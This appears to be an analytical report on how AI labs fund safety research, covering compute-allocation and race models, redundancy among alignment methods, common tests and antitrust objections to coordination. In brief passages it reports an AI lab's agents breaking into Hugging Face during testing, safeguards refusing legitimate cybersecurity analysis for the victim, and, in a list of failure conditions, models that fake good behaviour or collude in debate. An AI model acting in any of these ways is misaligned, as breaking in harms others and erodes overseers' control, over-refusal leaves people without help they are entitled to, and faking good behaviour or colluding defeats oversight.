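Suppose first that all the compute for extra safety work comes out of customers' share and the lab keeps the split constant. Safety's share of compute rises from 5 to 14.8 percent, customers' share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. If the lab does more of the safety work early, the probability falls to 51 percent for the same loss of services. If the probability starts at 25 percent instead of 75, the early schedule lowers it to 14 percent. In both cases, the early schedule cuts cumulative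 hazard by about 49 percent.

Early safety work does more than later work because the knowledge gained reduces the danger in every month that follows. It also takes less service away from customers. A tenth of the lab's chips provides far less service at the start than at the end, because the lab's compute doubles every six months and its models keep improving. The best schedule that Gan found puts more than a third of compute into safety at first and returns to 5 percent halfway through the capability gains. This result relies on the assumption that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the number of chips. Otherwise, later work would benefit from having more chips.

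The early schedule loses about 22 percent fewer services per unit of cumulative hazard than the constant one. If three labs each spent a fifth of their budgets on the same findings, ending all duplication would save them only about 13 percent. If Gan's assumptions are roughly right, a lab could gain more by doing its own safety work earlier than by joining an agreement to end duplication.

Larger budgets reduce the risk further, but at a rapidly rising price. The table assumes that customers can use all the compute freed from capability research once the takeoff period ends.

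| Services customers give up | Risk if only customers pay | Risk if capability research can pay too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% |

If all the compute comes from customers, the first 11.5 percent of services given up reduces hazard at an average of 0.17 percent of services for each 0.01 of H. Between the last two rows, the same reduction takes 3.9 percent of services, more than twenty times as much. The source of the compute hardly matters for a small programme but makes a large difference for a big one, because losing another chip affects customers more when they have less compute left.

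If the split is constant and safety gets 14.8 percent, each percentage point moved from capability research to safety delays the end of the takeoff period by about three days. Because the delay gives more time for learning, that point reduces hazard 25 percent more than a point moved from customers. But the delay also postpones better models and the date when the research chips become available to customers.

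The loss from that second delay depends on how many of the chips customers could use. Gan finds that if customers would use more than 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after the takeoff period, taking extra safety compute from them loses less than taking it from capability research. Below that threshold, the reverse is true. In the main case customers end up with 95 percent, so the extra compute should come from them. If chips built for research turned out to be unsuitable for serving customers, the customers' share would stay at 45 percent and research should contribute.

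The threshold depends on the lab's circumstances. According to Gan, once capability research takes more than 64 percent of a lab's compute, it is a better place to take compute from than customers, however much customers could use. This is because losing one percentage point of compute slows research less when its share is that large. The registration statement that Anthropic filed in October 2026 implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of the year, leaving at least 73 percent for other uses. Gan concludes from these figures that a regulator should fund extra safety work by slowing capability research.

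That conclusion is reasonable but not secure. The 73 percent includes free users and the company's internal use, so the true research share could be below the 64 percent threshold. An estimate for OpenAI puts research at only about half of its compute spending in 2025. The threshold also depends heavily on how quickly customers' benefit from extra compute diminishes. Gan tests two alternative assumptions, which give thresholds of 43 percent and 240 percent. A threshold above 100 percent means research is always the cheaper source.

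How far the risk falls also depends on assumptions. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from the AI Futures Project's 75 percent to 40 percent. If the pause lowered it only to 50 percent, the early schedule would leave a risk of 58 percent instead of 51 percent. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. In one test where the danger continues afterwards, a constant split with the same service budget leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99 percent.

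A result for one lab holds for an industry only if rivals do not respond, and Gan represents competition only as a 12-month limit on delay. Suppose that three labs contributed equally to the 75 percent risk, and that only one adopted the early schedule and did not share its findings. If its own hazard fell by 49 percent and the others changed nothing, the total risk would fall to about 69 percent, not 51. Some of the lab's customers would presumably also move to a competitor, because the schedule initially leaves them less than 17 percent of the lab's compute instead of 45. The competitor could then use the added revenue to develop faster.

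### Safety that pays for itself

Labs need no agreement to pay for safety that earns them money. Tsoy studies how far this motive goes for a model provider and the firms that build on its model, such as travel agencies that offer their customers chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency can train the model further on its own data or pay more for a model that the provider has already made safer.

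If the provider trains on n units of safety data and an agency adds k units of its own, the agency's protection is

k + n^ρ

where ρ is between 0 and 1 because general data suit a particular agency less well than its own. Each agency has a target level of protection, which is higher when accidents are costly and lower when data are expensive. It invests only if the provider's work leaves it short of the target, and then it makes up exactly the difference. The provider pays nothing for accidents in the main model, but it can charge more for safer access. Its reward for investing grows with the number of agencies, since one improvement helps them all.

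The size of the provider's shortfall depends on how well it bargains over fees. While agencies are still adding data of their own, and if they pay by subscription, its investment as a fraction of the best level is

φ^(1/(1−ρ))

where φ is the provider's bargaining power. If φ and ρ are both one half, the provider supplies a quarter of the best amount. The table works this out for eight agencies that each want five units of protection, with data equally expensive for everyone. The provider starts with one free unit of data, and the numbers are invented.

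| | Provider's data | Protection this gives each agency | Data each agency adds | Total data bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions | 4 | 2 | 3 | 27 |
| Best for the industry, given the agencies' target | 16 | 4 | 1 | 23 |

Every agency is equally safe in both rows, so fragmentation here raises the cost of safety without reducing the amount. Separate decisions cost 17 percent more because eight agencies each pay for protection that the provider could have supplied to all of them at once. If the provider's work already exceeded the agencies' target, the agencies would add nothing, and any shortfall in the provider's work would make the products less safe.

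An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so the agencies invest more than would maximize their joint profits. That may not be too much for the public, because joint profits leave out any harm to consumers that the firms don't pay for. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum raises investment, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. A subsidy to the provider, financed partly by taxing the firms that benefit, might correct its underinvestment.

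Catastrophic risks lie outside the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is delayed, widely spread or hard to trace. Much of the damage also falls on people who are not their customers, such as the victims of fake intimate images. Similarly, *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a company that builds a reliable test of what AI systems can do collects only part of the test's value to society, and so invests too little in keeping it valid.

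A result from computer security suggests a rough limit on private spending. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under fairly broad assumptions, an organisation should never spend more than about 37 percent of its expected loss on protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their rule to controls on AI agents, and Tsoy's formula for accident costs has the same form as one of theirs. Consider a company worth $500 billion with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that would destroy it. Its own expected loss is $5 billion, so the rule caps its spending on prevention at just under $2 billion. If the catastrophe also killed everyone in the United States, the expected loss of life, valued at $10 million a person, would be about $34 trillion.

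## The case for separate safety programmes

Putting the whole safety budget into one method is risky, however large the budget is. The method may not work, and labs may not notice until many of them depend on it. Separate programmes can protect against this if they really differ, and that protection may justify some duplicated research.

### Several methods at once

Suppose three labs want to detect deception in AI models, and any one method has a 30 percent chance of working. If the labs try three independent methods, the chance that all of them fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3 percent, so the chance that at least one works is 65.7 percent. If all three labs try the same method, and the extra teams don't make it more likely to work, the chance is still 30 percent.

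Real methods are rarely fully independent, because they may rely on the same assumption. A simple way to represent this is to suppose that the three methods succeed or fail together with probability r, and that otherwise their results are independent. The correlation between any two methods is then r, and the chance that at least one of the three works is 0.657 − 0.357r. In the table, each method costs $100 million to try. The first alone costs $3.3 million for each percentage point it adds to the chance of success.

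| Correlation (r) | Chance that at least one works | Points added by the second and third methods | Cost per added point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.7% | 35.7 | $5.6 million |
| 0.25 | 56.8% | 26.8 | $7.5 million |
| 0.5 | 47.9% | 17.9 | $11.2 million |
| 0.75 | 38.9% | 8.9 | $22.4 million |
| 1 | 30% | 0 | no gain |

An extra method costs more per point than the first, even when the two are independent, because it sometimes succeeds where the first would have worked anyway. A correlation of one half between them doubles the extra method's cost per point. Extra methods are therefore worth funding only if the finding is valuable enough.

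A single programme could also try the methods one after another and stop at the first success. That would cost $219 million on average instead of $300 million, for the same 65.7 percent chance of success. But it could take three times as long. It also works only if a success is easy to recognise, and a safety method may look successful for years before it fails.

The main reply to this argument is that separate labs have no particular reason to choose different methods. Suppose one method has a 30 percent chance of working and two less fashionable ones have 20 percent each. Three labs deciding alone might all pick the favourite, and their combined chance would be 30 percent. A joint programme could assign one method to each lab and raise that chance to 55 percent, even though two labs would have less promising methods.

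### Techniques that fail together

Labs usually combine several safeguards so that an accident happens only if all of them fail, an approach engineers call defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that its benefit depends heavily on how correlated the failures are. If ten techniques each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10 percent of the time, so using ten is no safer than using one.

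Even a small correlation between failures removes most of the protection. In the model above, raising r from zero to 1 percent raises the chance of a joint failure from one in ten billion to about one in a thousand. A mediocre technique that fails for different reasons can therefore be more useful than a good one that resembles what a lab already has. If the existing safeguard fails 10 percent of the time, adding an independent one that fails half the time cuts the risk to 5 percent, while adding one with exactly the same weaknesses leaves it at 10 percent.

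Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques, which are ways of making an AI system behave as people intend, and ask which of seven conditions might make each one fail. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit into the way labs already train models. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the second replaces the human judgments with an AI's, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including a sudden jump in capabilities and a model that learns early to fake good behaviour.

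Two other techniques have fewer weaknesses, but they cost more or produce less capable systems. "Scientist AI" would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person breaks hard tasks into pieces that weaker AI systems can handle, and the systems learn from the results. Dung and Mai expect private labs to avoid such techniques for fear of falling behind, while publicly funded programmes are under less pressure and could pursue them.

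The remaining two techniques have moderate costs and largely make up for each other's weaknesses. In AI debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge, which could expose a deceptive model but would not help if the debaters colluded. Representation engineering alters the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. It doesn't depend on debaters, but a model that becomes deceptive early might fool it. Dung and Mai think frontier labs are well placed to study how to combine the two, though nobody knows yet whether debate works in practice.

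These classifications come from reasoning about each technique, not from experiments, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. If the classifications are roughly right, competition has produced less variety than defenders of separate spending would hope. Several labs with separate budgets have relied on cheap techniques closely related to one method, and a joint programme could fund the kinds that are missing.

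The managers of a joint fund would need to know which methods were really different. A single committee could finance five projects that all rested on a mistake its members shared. Separate programmes have the advantage of separate decision-makers. A joint fund could keep some of that advantage by dividing its money among several panels that choose projects independently.

### One fault at every lab

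A common safety test creates a similar risk. Suppose three labs have each built a model with a dangerous flaw, and a test misses such a flaw 10 percent of the time. The labs can share one test, which will either catch all three flaws or miss all three, or each can use its own test, with independent errors.

| Arrangement | All three flawed models pass | At least one flawed model passes |
|---|---|---|
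| One common test | 10% | 10% |
| A different test at each lab | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| All three tests on every model | Less than one in a million | 0.3% |

Using a different test at each lab makes it much less likely that all the labs fail at once, but more likely that at least one does. Which matters more depends on the harm. If one company's product gives bad medical advice, its customers can switch to another, so it helps if other labs do not share the fault. If any single lab could cause a global catastrophe, it would help little that the others were unaffected, and using a different test at each lab would be worse than using one test everywhere. Running all three tests at every lab is the safest arrangement by far, but the labs would need to share their tests and carry out nine test runs instead of three.

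Separate labs can also leave a large part of the economy exposed to one fault. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so a defect at any one of them could cause losses for many insurers' clients at once. It recommends more cooperation, including a shared database of incidents and a joint research body. Insurers have cooperated in this way before, founding Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity, and pooled malpractice data later helped doctors reduce deaths. Companies can pool information about failures without adopting the same safeguards.

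Differences between developers' safeguards can help the victim of an attack, as an incident in July 2026 illustrates. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Hugging Face could not use Anthropic's models to analyse the attack because their safeguards blocked the cybersecurity questions, so it used GLM, an openly available Chinese model. If every developer had applied the same restrictions, Hugging Face might have had no suitable model. Attackers can also use less restricted models, so the case doesn't show that looser safeguards are better overall.

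### Similar technologies and early deployment

Choi and colleagues also link similarity to the danger that competing firms release their systems too soon. Their model has two firms and two periods. Each firm's technology may be safe or unsafe, and the firm pays for only part of the harm an unsafe one causes. If a firm deploys in the first period, everyone learns whether its technology is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it is unsafe. If the firm waits, it can run a private beta test, which never rejects a safe technology but may miss an unsafe one. A firm that deploys first keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives, provided its technology proves safe.

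In the simplest case the beta tests are perfect. Deployment then teaches the firms nothing that a test would not, and the model assumes that early deployment loses money on average. Two firms that wanted to maximise their joint profit would both wait. But each can gain by going first, and the size of that gain is

chance that both technologies are safe × (first mover's market share − ½) × profit in the second period

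The first term appears because a head start is useful only if the rival also has a safe product to sell. Similar technologies are more likely to both be safe, so similarity raises the gain.

Suppose, for example, that each technology has a 60 percent chance of being unsafe. A firm with the market to itself earns $100 million a period from a safe technology and loses $75 million on an unsafe one. A first mover keeps 65 percent of the market. A firm that deploys early and alone then loses an average of $5 million in the first period. If both firms deploy early, they share the market and lose an average of $2.5 million each.

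| Correlation between the technologies | Chance that both are safe | Gain from going first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | $2.4 million | Both wait |
| 0.5 | 28% | $4.2 million | Both wait or both deploy |
| 1 | 40% | $6.0 million | Both deploy |

Going first is not worth even the shared loss if the firms' technologies are independent, but it is worth the whole loss if they are identical, so each firm then deploys whatever it expects the other to do. At a correlation of one half, each firm deploys only if it expects its rival to, even though both would earn more by waiting. Choi and colleagues attribute this to a fear of missing out.

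This effect is stronger when the technology is more likely to be unsafe. If λ is the chance that a technology is unsafe, replacing independent technologies with identical ones multiplies the gain from going first by 1 / (1 − λ). That factor is 2.5 in the example, but with a 10 percent chance of being unsafe it would be only 1.11, and similarity would hardly affect the race.

Similarity can also make firms wait too long, at least as judged by their own profits. If beta tests are imperfect and the technologies are identical, a rival's deployment is the best test available, and the rival bears the risk. Suppose the chance that a technology is unsafe is now 68 percent, beta tests catch three quarters of unsafe technologies, and the other numbers are unchanged.

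| First period | Firm A's expected profit | Firm B's expected profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | $4.8 million | $4.8 million | $9.7 million |
| A deploys, B waits | $1.8 million | $11.2 million | $13.0 million |
| Both deploy | $6.5 million | $6.5 million | $13.0 million |

The firms' combined earnings would be highest if at least one deployed early. But each does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait. In the general version of the model, firms deploy too early at moderate levels of risk and too late at higher ones. When the risk is higher still, they wait whether or not they cooperate. Both mistakes tend to occur when beta tests are neither very good nor very bad, so better testing does not always help.

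Joint profit again leaves out harm to the public. When that harm is very large and the two periods matter about equally, Choi and colleagues find that society is best off if nobody deploys early, so a delay caused by free-riding is good for society. Maximising joint profit would give firms the right incentive only if their liability were set correctly. For example, if consumers gained $3 for every dollar of profit, the firms should bear a quarter of the harm.

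The model therefore supports coordination on release dates and variety in technology. A joint safety programme could make the race worse if it made the labs' systems more alike while the labs still competed over release dates. Choi and colleagues suggest giving academic researchers more access to computing power and data, partly to encourage different approaches. But their model leaves out spending on safety, so it cannot show what variety is worth per dollar. It also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product without further damage, and waiting to learn from a rival's accident makes sense only if the world survives the accident.

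### Outside checks and a reputation for safety

Researchers may be slow to find faults in a method that they or their colleagues invented. A rival's staff have less reason to protect it, and if the rival has its own safety programme, some of them will know how to test it. When OpenAI and Anthropic examined each other's models in 2025, each used its own expertise, though they needed an agreement to do so. A joint programme that absorbed both teams might have lost that second opinion.

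Labs might also compete to be seen as safe. David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, made this argument in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He wrote that customers already punish models that behave unpredictably, that labs could face huge product-liability claims after a serious cyberattack, and that the leading labs could slow down without anyone's permission. He gave no figures. Tsoy's model supports the argument only for the everyday faults that customers notice.

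At least one lab has accepted some delay on its own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a November 2026 post that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Hot Air, 2026) quotes the post but is otherwise hostile to him. The delay doesn't show that reputation was the motive or that competitors followed.

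Comparison with rivals can also make a lab complacent. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, considers Anthropic's safety culture stronger than OpenAI's, but describes some Anthropic staff as confident that they will muddle through because they are more competent than other labs. These are one observer's impressions from conversations and are weak evidence about the industry as a whole, but they suggest that being the safest of several labs may be too low a standard.

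Common tests could help labs compete on safety. A customer who wants the safer of two models cannot easily compare them if each company publishes results from a different test. The labs could agree on a few tests for comparison and keep their own to find problems the common ones miss.

### Rules that protect the leaders

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to coordination for another reason. In September 2026, the heads of several leading labs called for slower development and more cooperation between competitors. Gomez called their plan "a cartel by another name" (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). He considers the risks real and wants a globally coordinated response (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*), but he objects to a few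 companies writing the rules. He thinks the public and governments should write them in consultation with industry.

A common rule could favour large labs even if it was well intended. An audit costing $20 million is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but 20 percent for one with sales of $100 million. Rules on who may release a model can do more damage than fees. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from aicentral, points out that a lab helping to decide when a model is too dangerous to release has some influence over whether a competitor's model reaches the market. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares such arrangements to makers of branded drugs designing the approval process for cheap generics, with open-source models as the generics.

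Speed limits on AI development may also serve the leading labs' own interests. These labs spend enormous sums to stay ahead, and The American Conservative argues that a slower pace would let them cut this spending without fear that a more ambitious rival would overtake them. Customers would then bear part of the burden of risk reduction, through higher fees and fewer products. Higher fees mostly move money from customers to labs, but it is a real loss when services are never built or nobody can afford them.

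Amodei rejects the accusation. Fortune (2026) reports him saying that Anthropic tries hard to design proposals that slow frontier companies down, and Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly insisted that regulation should spare smaller developers. His intentions matter less than what a law requires. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require continuing assessment by licensed independent organisations only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, and no start-up is close to meeting those thresholds.

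Thresholds do not remove every obstacle. amuseonx, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, worries that too few organisations would qualify as assessors, so waiting for an appointment could amount to a ban. The bill addresses this by requiring the government to review the assessor market every year. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, go further and propose an expert agency responsible for both safety testing and competition, which would at least take the decisions away from the companies that stand to gain.

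The market-power objection is weak when anyone can use the joint research. A small company gains more from a free method than a large one does, because it could never have afforded to develop the method itself. The objection is much stronger when members keep the benefits to themselves. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a consortium that searches important software for security flaws, gave its members exclusive access to a powerful model. That access could help them commercially as well as improve security.

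### Negotiation, delay and the lowest standard

Agreements take time to reach, and labs continue to build more capable systems in the meantime. Informal cooperation can start quickly, but binding rules take longer. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by mid-September the three companies had been working together for several weeks. That same week, John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said that passing anything soon would be difficult, and it was uncertain whether a bill could pass by the end of the year. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei) compares this slowness to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello.

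A slow agreement can be worse than modest separate action. Suppose the hazard of catastrophe is 2 percent a month for 18 months. The cumulative hazard is then 0.36, which means a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. Separate programmes could cut the hazard by a fifth immediately, while a joint programme could halve it, but only after the labs had reached an agreement.

| Arrangement | Cumulative hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
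|---|---|---|
| Separate programmes, starting now | 0.288 | 25.0% |
| Joint programme after 6 months | 0.24 | 21.3% |
| Joint programme after 12 months | 0.30 | 25.9% |

With these invented numbers, the joint programme is better only if the labs agree within about 11 months. But they can continue their own safety work while they negotiate. If they cut the hazard by a fifth during the talks and by half afterwards, even an agreement that took 12 months would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 22 percent. Delay is therefore a stronger reason to begin separate work at once than to avoid negotiating. The case against negotiating is stronger when a lab postpones its own precautions because it expects a common rule to replace them.

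An agreement that everyone must accept may also settle at the level of the least willing participant. Suppose that three labs acting alone would lower cumulative hazard by 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02, for a total of 0.18. If they agree on a minimum of 0.02 each and change nothing else, the total stays at 0.18 and the negotiation brings no benefit. If the two more careful labs treat the minimum as all that anyone expects of them and cut back to it, the total falls to 0.06.

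However, the least willing lab might accept more than it would do alone if the rule also bound its rivals. The total would rise to 0.21 with a minimum of 0.05 and no reduction by the other two. A common rule is therefore most likely to help if it sets a minimum and leaves labs and governments free to demand more.

A dispute over a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 shows how hard that can be to arrange. The draft would have overridden some state laws on AI safety. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said that Congress should do this only in exchange for a very strong national standard. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi judged that the draft did not offer one. Cimino replied to critics that the text left out some of what Anthropic wanted and that the company would revise the section on state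 laws. He said the section was included because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass a bill that places no limits on regulation.

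## Whether labs cancel out safety gains by developing faster

Supporters of the three positions disagree about what labs would do if their systems became safer. A lab that is developing slowly for fear of a catastrophe has less reason to do so once the danger falls, so it may speed up and lose part of the safety gain. If this offset is large, separate safety budgets buy less protection than they seem to, and a common rule on speed would let the same spending reduce more risk. If it is small, how much labs spend matters more than whether they agree on a pace. Gan uses a race model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* to quantify the offset, though the model's inputs are assumptions.

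### Three labs and a prize for arriving early

In the model, three equal labs each develop their own system on their own chips during the takeoff period. Each lab devotes a fixed share of its compute to capability research. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest serves customers. If the labs devote 50 percent to capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months. Because stronger models speed up research, the labs cover the second half of the capability scale in the last three months, and that half accounts for three quarters of the cumulative hazard.

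At each moment a lab's hazard is

(h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger from a system of the current capability existing for a month, k is the danger of moving to a stronger one, and S is safety knowledge. Slowing down reduces risk only if the added knowledge lowers risk by more than the longer exposure at each level of capability raises it.

If no lab causes a catastrophe, each keeps the value of its business, and one of them also wins a prize, which represents commercial leadership. A lab's expected payoff is

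chance of no catastrophe × discount for waiting × (value of the business + chance of winning × prize)

Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies the lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, and Gan sets κ at 0.075. So a lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level.

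### When a lab accepts one more month of delay

Let V be the amount by which the industry's cumulative hazard falls if all N labs take one month longer. If only one lab takes the extra month, the hazard falls by V/N. That lab pays for the whole delay itself. It loses r, the monthly discount rate, because its gains arrive later. It also loses κ(N − 1)π/N through its lower chance of winning, where π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. So it accepts the month if

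V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing lab's condition:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together, so none falls behind, and the industry takes the full reduction in hazard into account. It accepts the month's delay if V ≥ r.

Gan assumes three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month and a prize worth half of the total. Under these assumptions, a racing lab accepts a month of delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard, H, by at least 0.0075 + 0.075, or about 0.083. Under the common rule, the industry as a whole would accept a month of delay that lowered H by 0.0025.

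At 50 percent research, the knowledge gained in an extra month would lower H by about 0.108, and the longer exposure would raise it by about 0.026. As labs slow down, each extra month has less danger left to remove, so V falls. Racing labs stop slowing down when V falls to 8.3 percent, whereas labs under a common rule keep slowing down until it falls to 0.25 percent.

| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
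|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| The same, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first row is a starting point rather than a prediction, because the 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that three racing labs would settle on 50 percent research. The other rows are results that depend on the choice of κ. If a head start mattered half as much, three labs would put only 8 percent of compute into capability research and the risk would be 49 percent.

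The common rule almost stops capability research for more than five years. That is hard to imagine if a developer outside the agreement could take the lead, so the last row limits the delay. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country's closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Most of the gain from delay comes early. The first 12 months lower H by an average of 0.063 each, and the next 39 by about 0.015 each.

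Labs race harder when there are more of them, because each has more rivals to take the prize from and takes into account a smaller share of the total danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar result by dividing a fixed pool of resources, but in Gan's model every new lab brings its own compute. If every new lab also adds its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as others join. Even then, total risk rises in all the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five labs.

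### How much of the race is about the prize

Racing labs go faster than a common rule would allow because they compete for the prize and because each counts only a third of the hazard it creates. These causes need different remedies. Sharing the prize would weaken the competition, while full liability would make each lab count more of the hazard.

If chance alone decided which lab won the prize, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent, closing 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if each lab first had to count all the danger it creates, the probability would fall to 33 percent, and then leaving the prize to chance would close only 39 percent of the original gap. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives the prize three times as much weight relative to the danger as a lab that counts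 all of it.

| | Racing risk of 75% | Racing risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Racing lab's threshold for a month of delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

At the lower risk level of 25 percent, the neglected hazard accounts for more of the gap, on average, than the prize does, so someone who thinks that level is closer to the truth should put relatively more hope in liability or insurance.

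The calculation stops working when the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent. Labs would then put more than half of their compute into research even without a prize, so no value of κ reproduces the assumed race. Jones cites survey medians of 5 and 10 percent, which are both in this range. Those surveys did not ask about an 18-month takeoff at full speed, which is presumably more dangerous than AI development in general, so they don't refute the higher figures. But the results do depend on a starting risk that is pessimistic compared with those medians.

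### What the offset costs

To measure the offset, Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent. The labs then know more at every stage, so another month of delay removes less danger and V falls below the racing threshold. They respond by increasing capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute, which is all that remains after safety. The risk falls to 53.6 percent.

The paper does not report what would have happened if research had stayed at 50 percent, but its equations give the answer. Safety knowledge grows in proportion to

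½ + ½ √(safety share / 5%)

At a share of 25 percent this comes to 1.618, so learning is 61.8 percent faster than before. The original rate was 0.0861 a month, which makes the extra knowledge 0.0532 a month. If t₀(F) is the month in which a lab reaches capability F on a scale from 0 to 1, the hazard at that level is multiplied by e^(−0.0532 · t₀(F)). Adding up the hazard over the whole scale gives

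H = ∫₀¹ 0.381 · e^(2.197F) · e^(−0.0532 · t₀(F)) dF ≈ 0.614

or a probability of 45.9 percent. The table adds a third case, in which the compute for safety comes out of capability research and customers keep their original share. Only the risk in the second row is Gan's own figure. The others are new calculations from the same equations.

| Response to a 25% safety share | Capability research | Customers | Length of takeoff | Risk | Fall in risk |
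|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research stays the same | 50% | 25% | 18 months | 46% | 29 points |
| Labs race harder | 75% | 0% | 16 months | 54% | 21 points |
| Customers keep their share | 30% | 45% | 21 months | 36% | 39 points |

The labs shift 20 percentage points of compute to safety in each case. Each point of risk reduction takes 0.69 points of compute if the labs don't respond by developing faster and 0.93 if they do, an increase of about 36 percent. The increase is 25 percent when risk is measured as cumulative hazard. A smaller programme that raises the safety share only to 10 percent has a similar problem. It would lower the risk to 65 percent with research unchanged but lowers it only to 67.5 percent in the race, so each point of risk reduction takes a third more compute.

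These increases are larger than the cost of duplication in the earlier example, where three labs that spent a fifth of their budgets on the same findings paid about 15 percent too much. They also exclude the effect on customers, who lose all 45 points of their compute instead of 20 when labs race harder, although they get the final models two months sooner. Per point of risk reduction, customers lose three times as much compute as they would if research had stayed at 50 percent.

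Even so, about three quarters of the gain survives. Supporters of larger budgets can fairly say that a 21-point reduction in risk is worth having without any agreement on speed. But the common rule with a 12-month limit on delay lowers the risk to 47 percent with safety still at 5 percent of compute. The racing labs face a higher risk than that even when they devote 25 percent of compute to safety.

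Labs respond to better safety methods the same way they respond to bigger safety budgets. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and labs kept the share of compute they devote to research unchanged, the risk would fall to 63 percent. But labs would raise that share to 61 percent, and the risk would be 66 percent. At the higher productivity levels Gan tested, racing labs lose 26 to 34 percent of the gain. A joint programme that published excellent safety findings could therefore lose part of their benefit if its members kept racing.

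A minimum for safety works much better when paired with a limit on capability research, as the third row of the table shows. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project's example sets minimums of 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety, which leaves only 5 percent for capability research.

### When the offset is complete, or absent

Economists call this behaviour risk compensation. In a well-known 1975 study, Peltzman argued that drivers largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Many later studies found little or no such effect, though the evidence for a large effect in NASCAR racing seems strong. Philip Trammell's *notes on risk compensation* explains why the size of the effect should vary, using the case of a single lab with no competitors.

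In an invented example, the lab chooses a level of capability C after other people have done an amount of safety work S, and the chance of survival is e^(−C/S). The lab values catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + 1, so survival is worth 1 even without AI. Its expected value is highest when C = S − 1, but it cannot usefully go beyond C = 3.

| Safety work (S) | Capability the lab chooses | Chance of survival |
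|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 3 | 83% |

Safety work backfires at first because it makes a technology that was too dangerous to use worth the risk. Once the lab is developing as fast as it can, it can't offset further safety work by speeding up, so that work reduces the risk in full. Trammell compares this with aviation. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. After people were flying regularly, further improvements made each flight much safer.

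How much labs are holding back now therefore matters a great deal. A reader of the essay objected that AI developers show little restraint and so have little to relax. Trammell broadly agreed but thought this could well change as systems offered greater rewards at greater risk. Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run by at least six weeks suggests some restraint, though not much.

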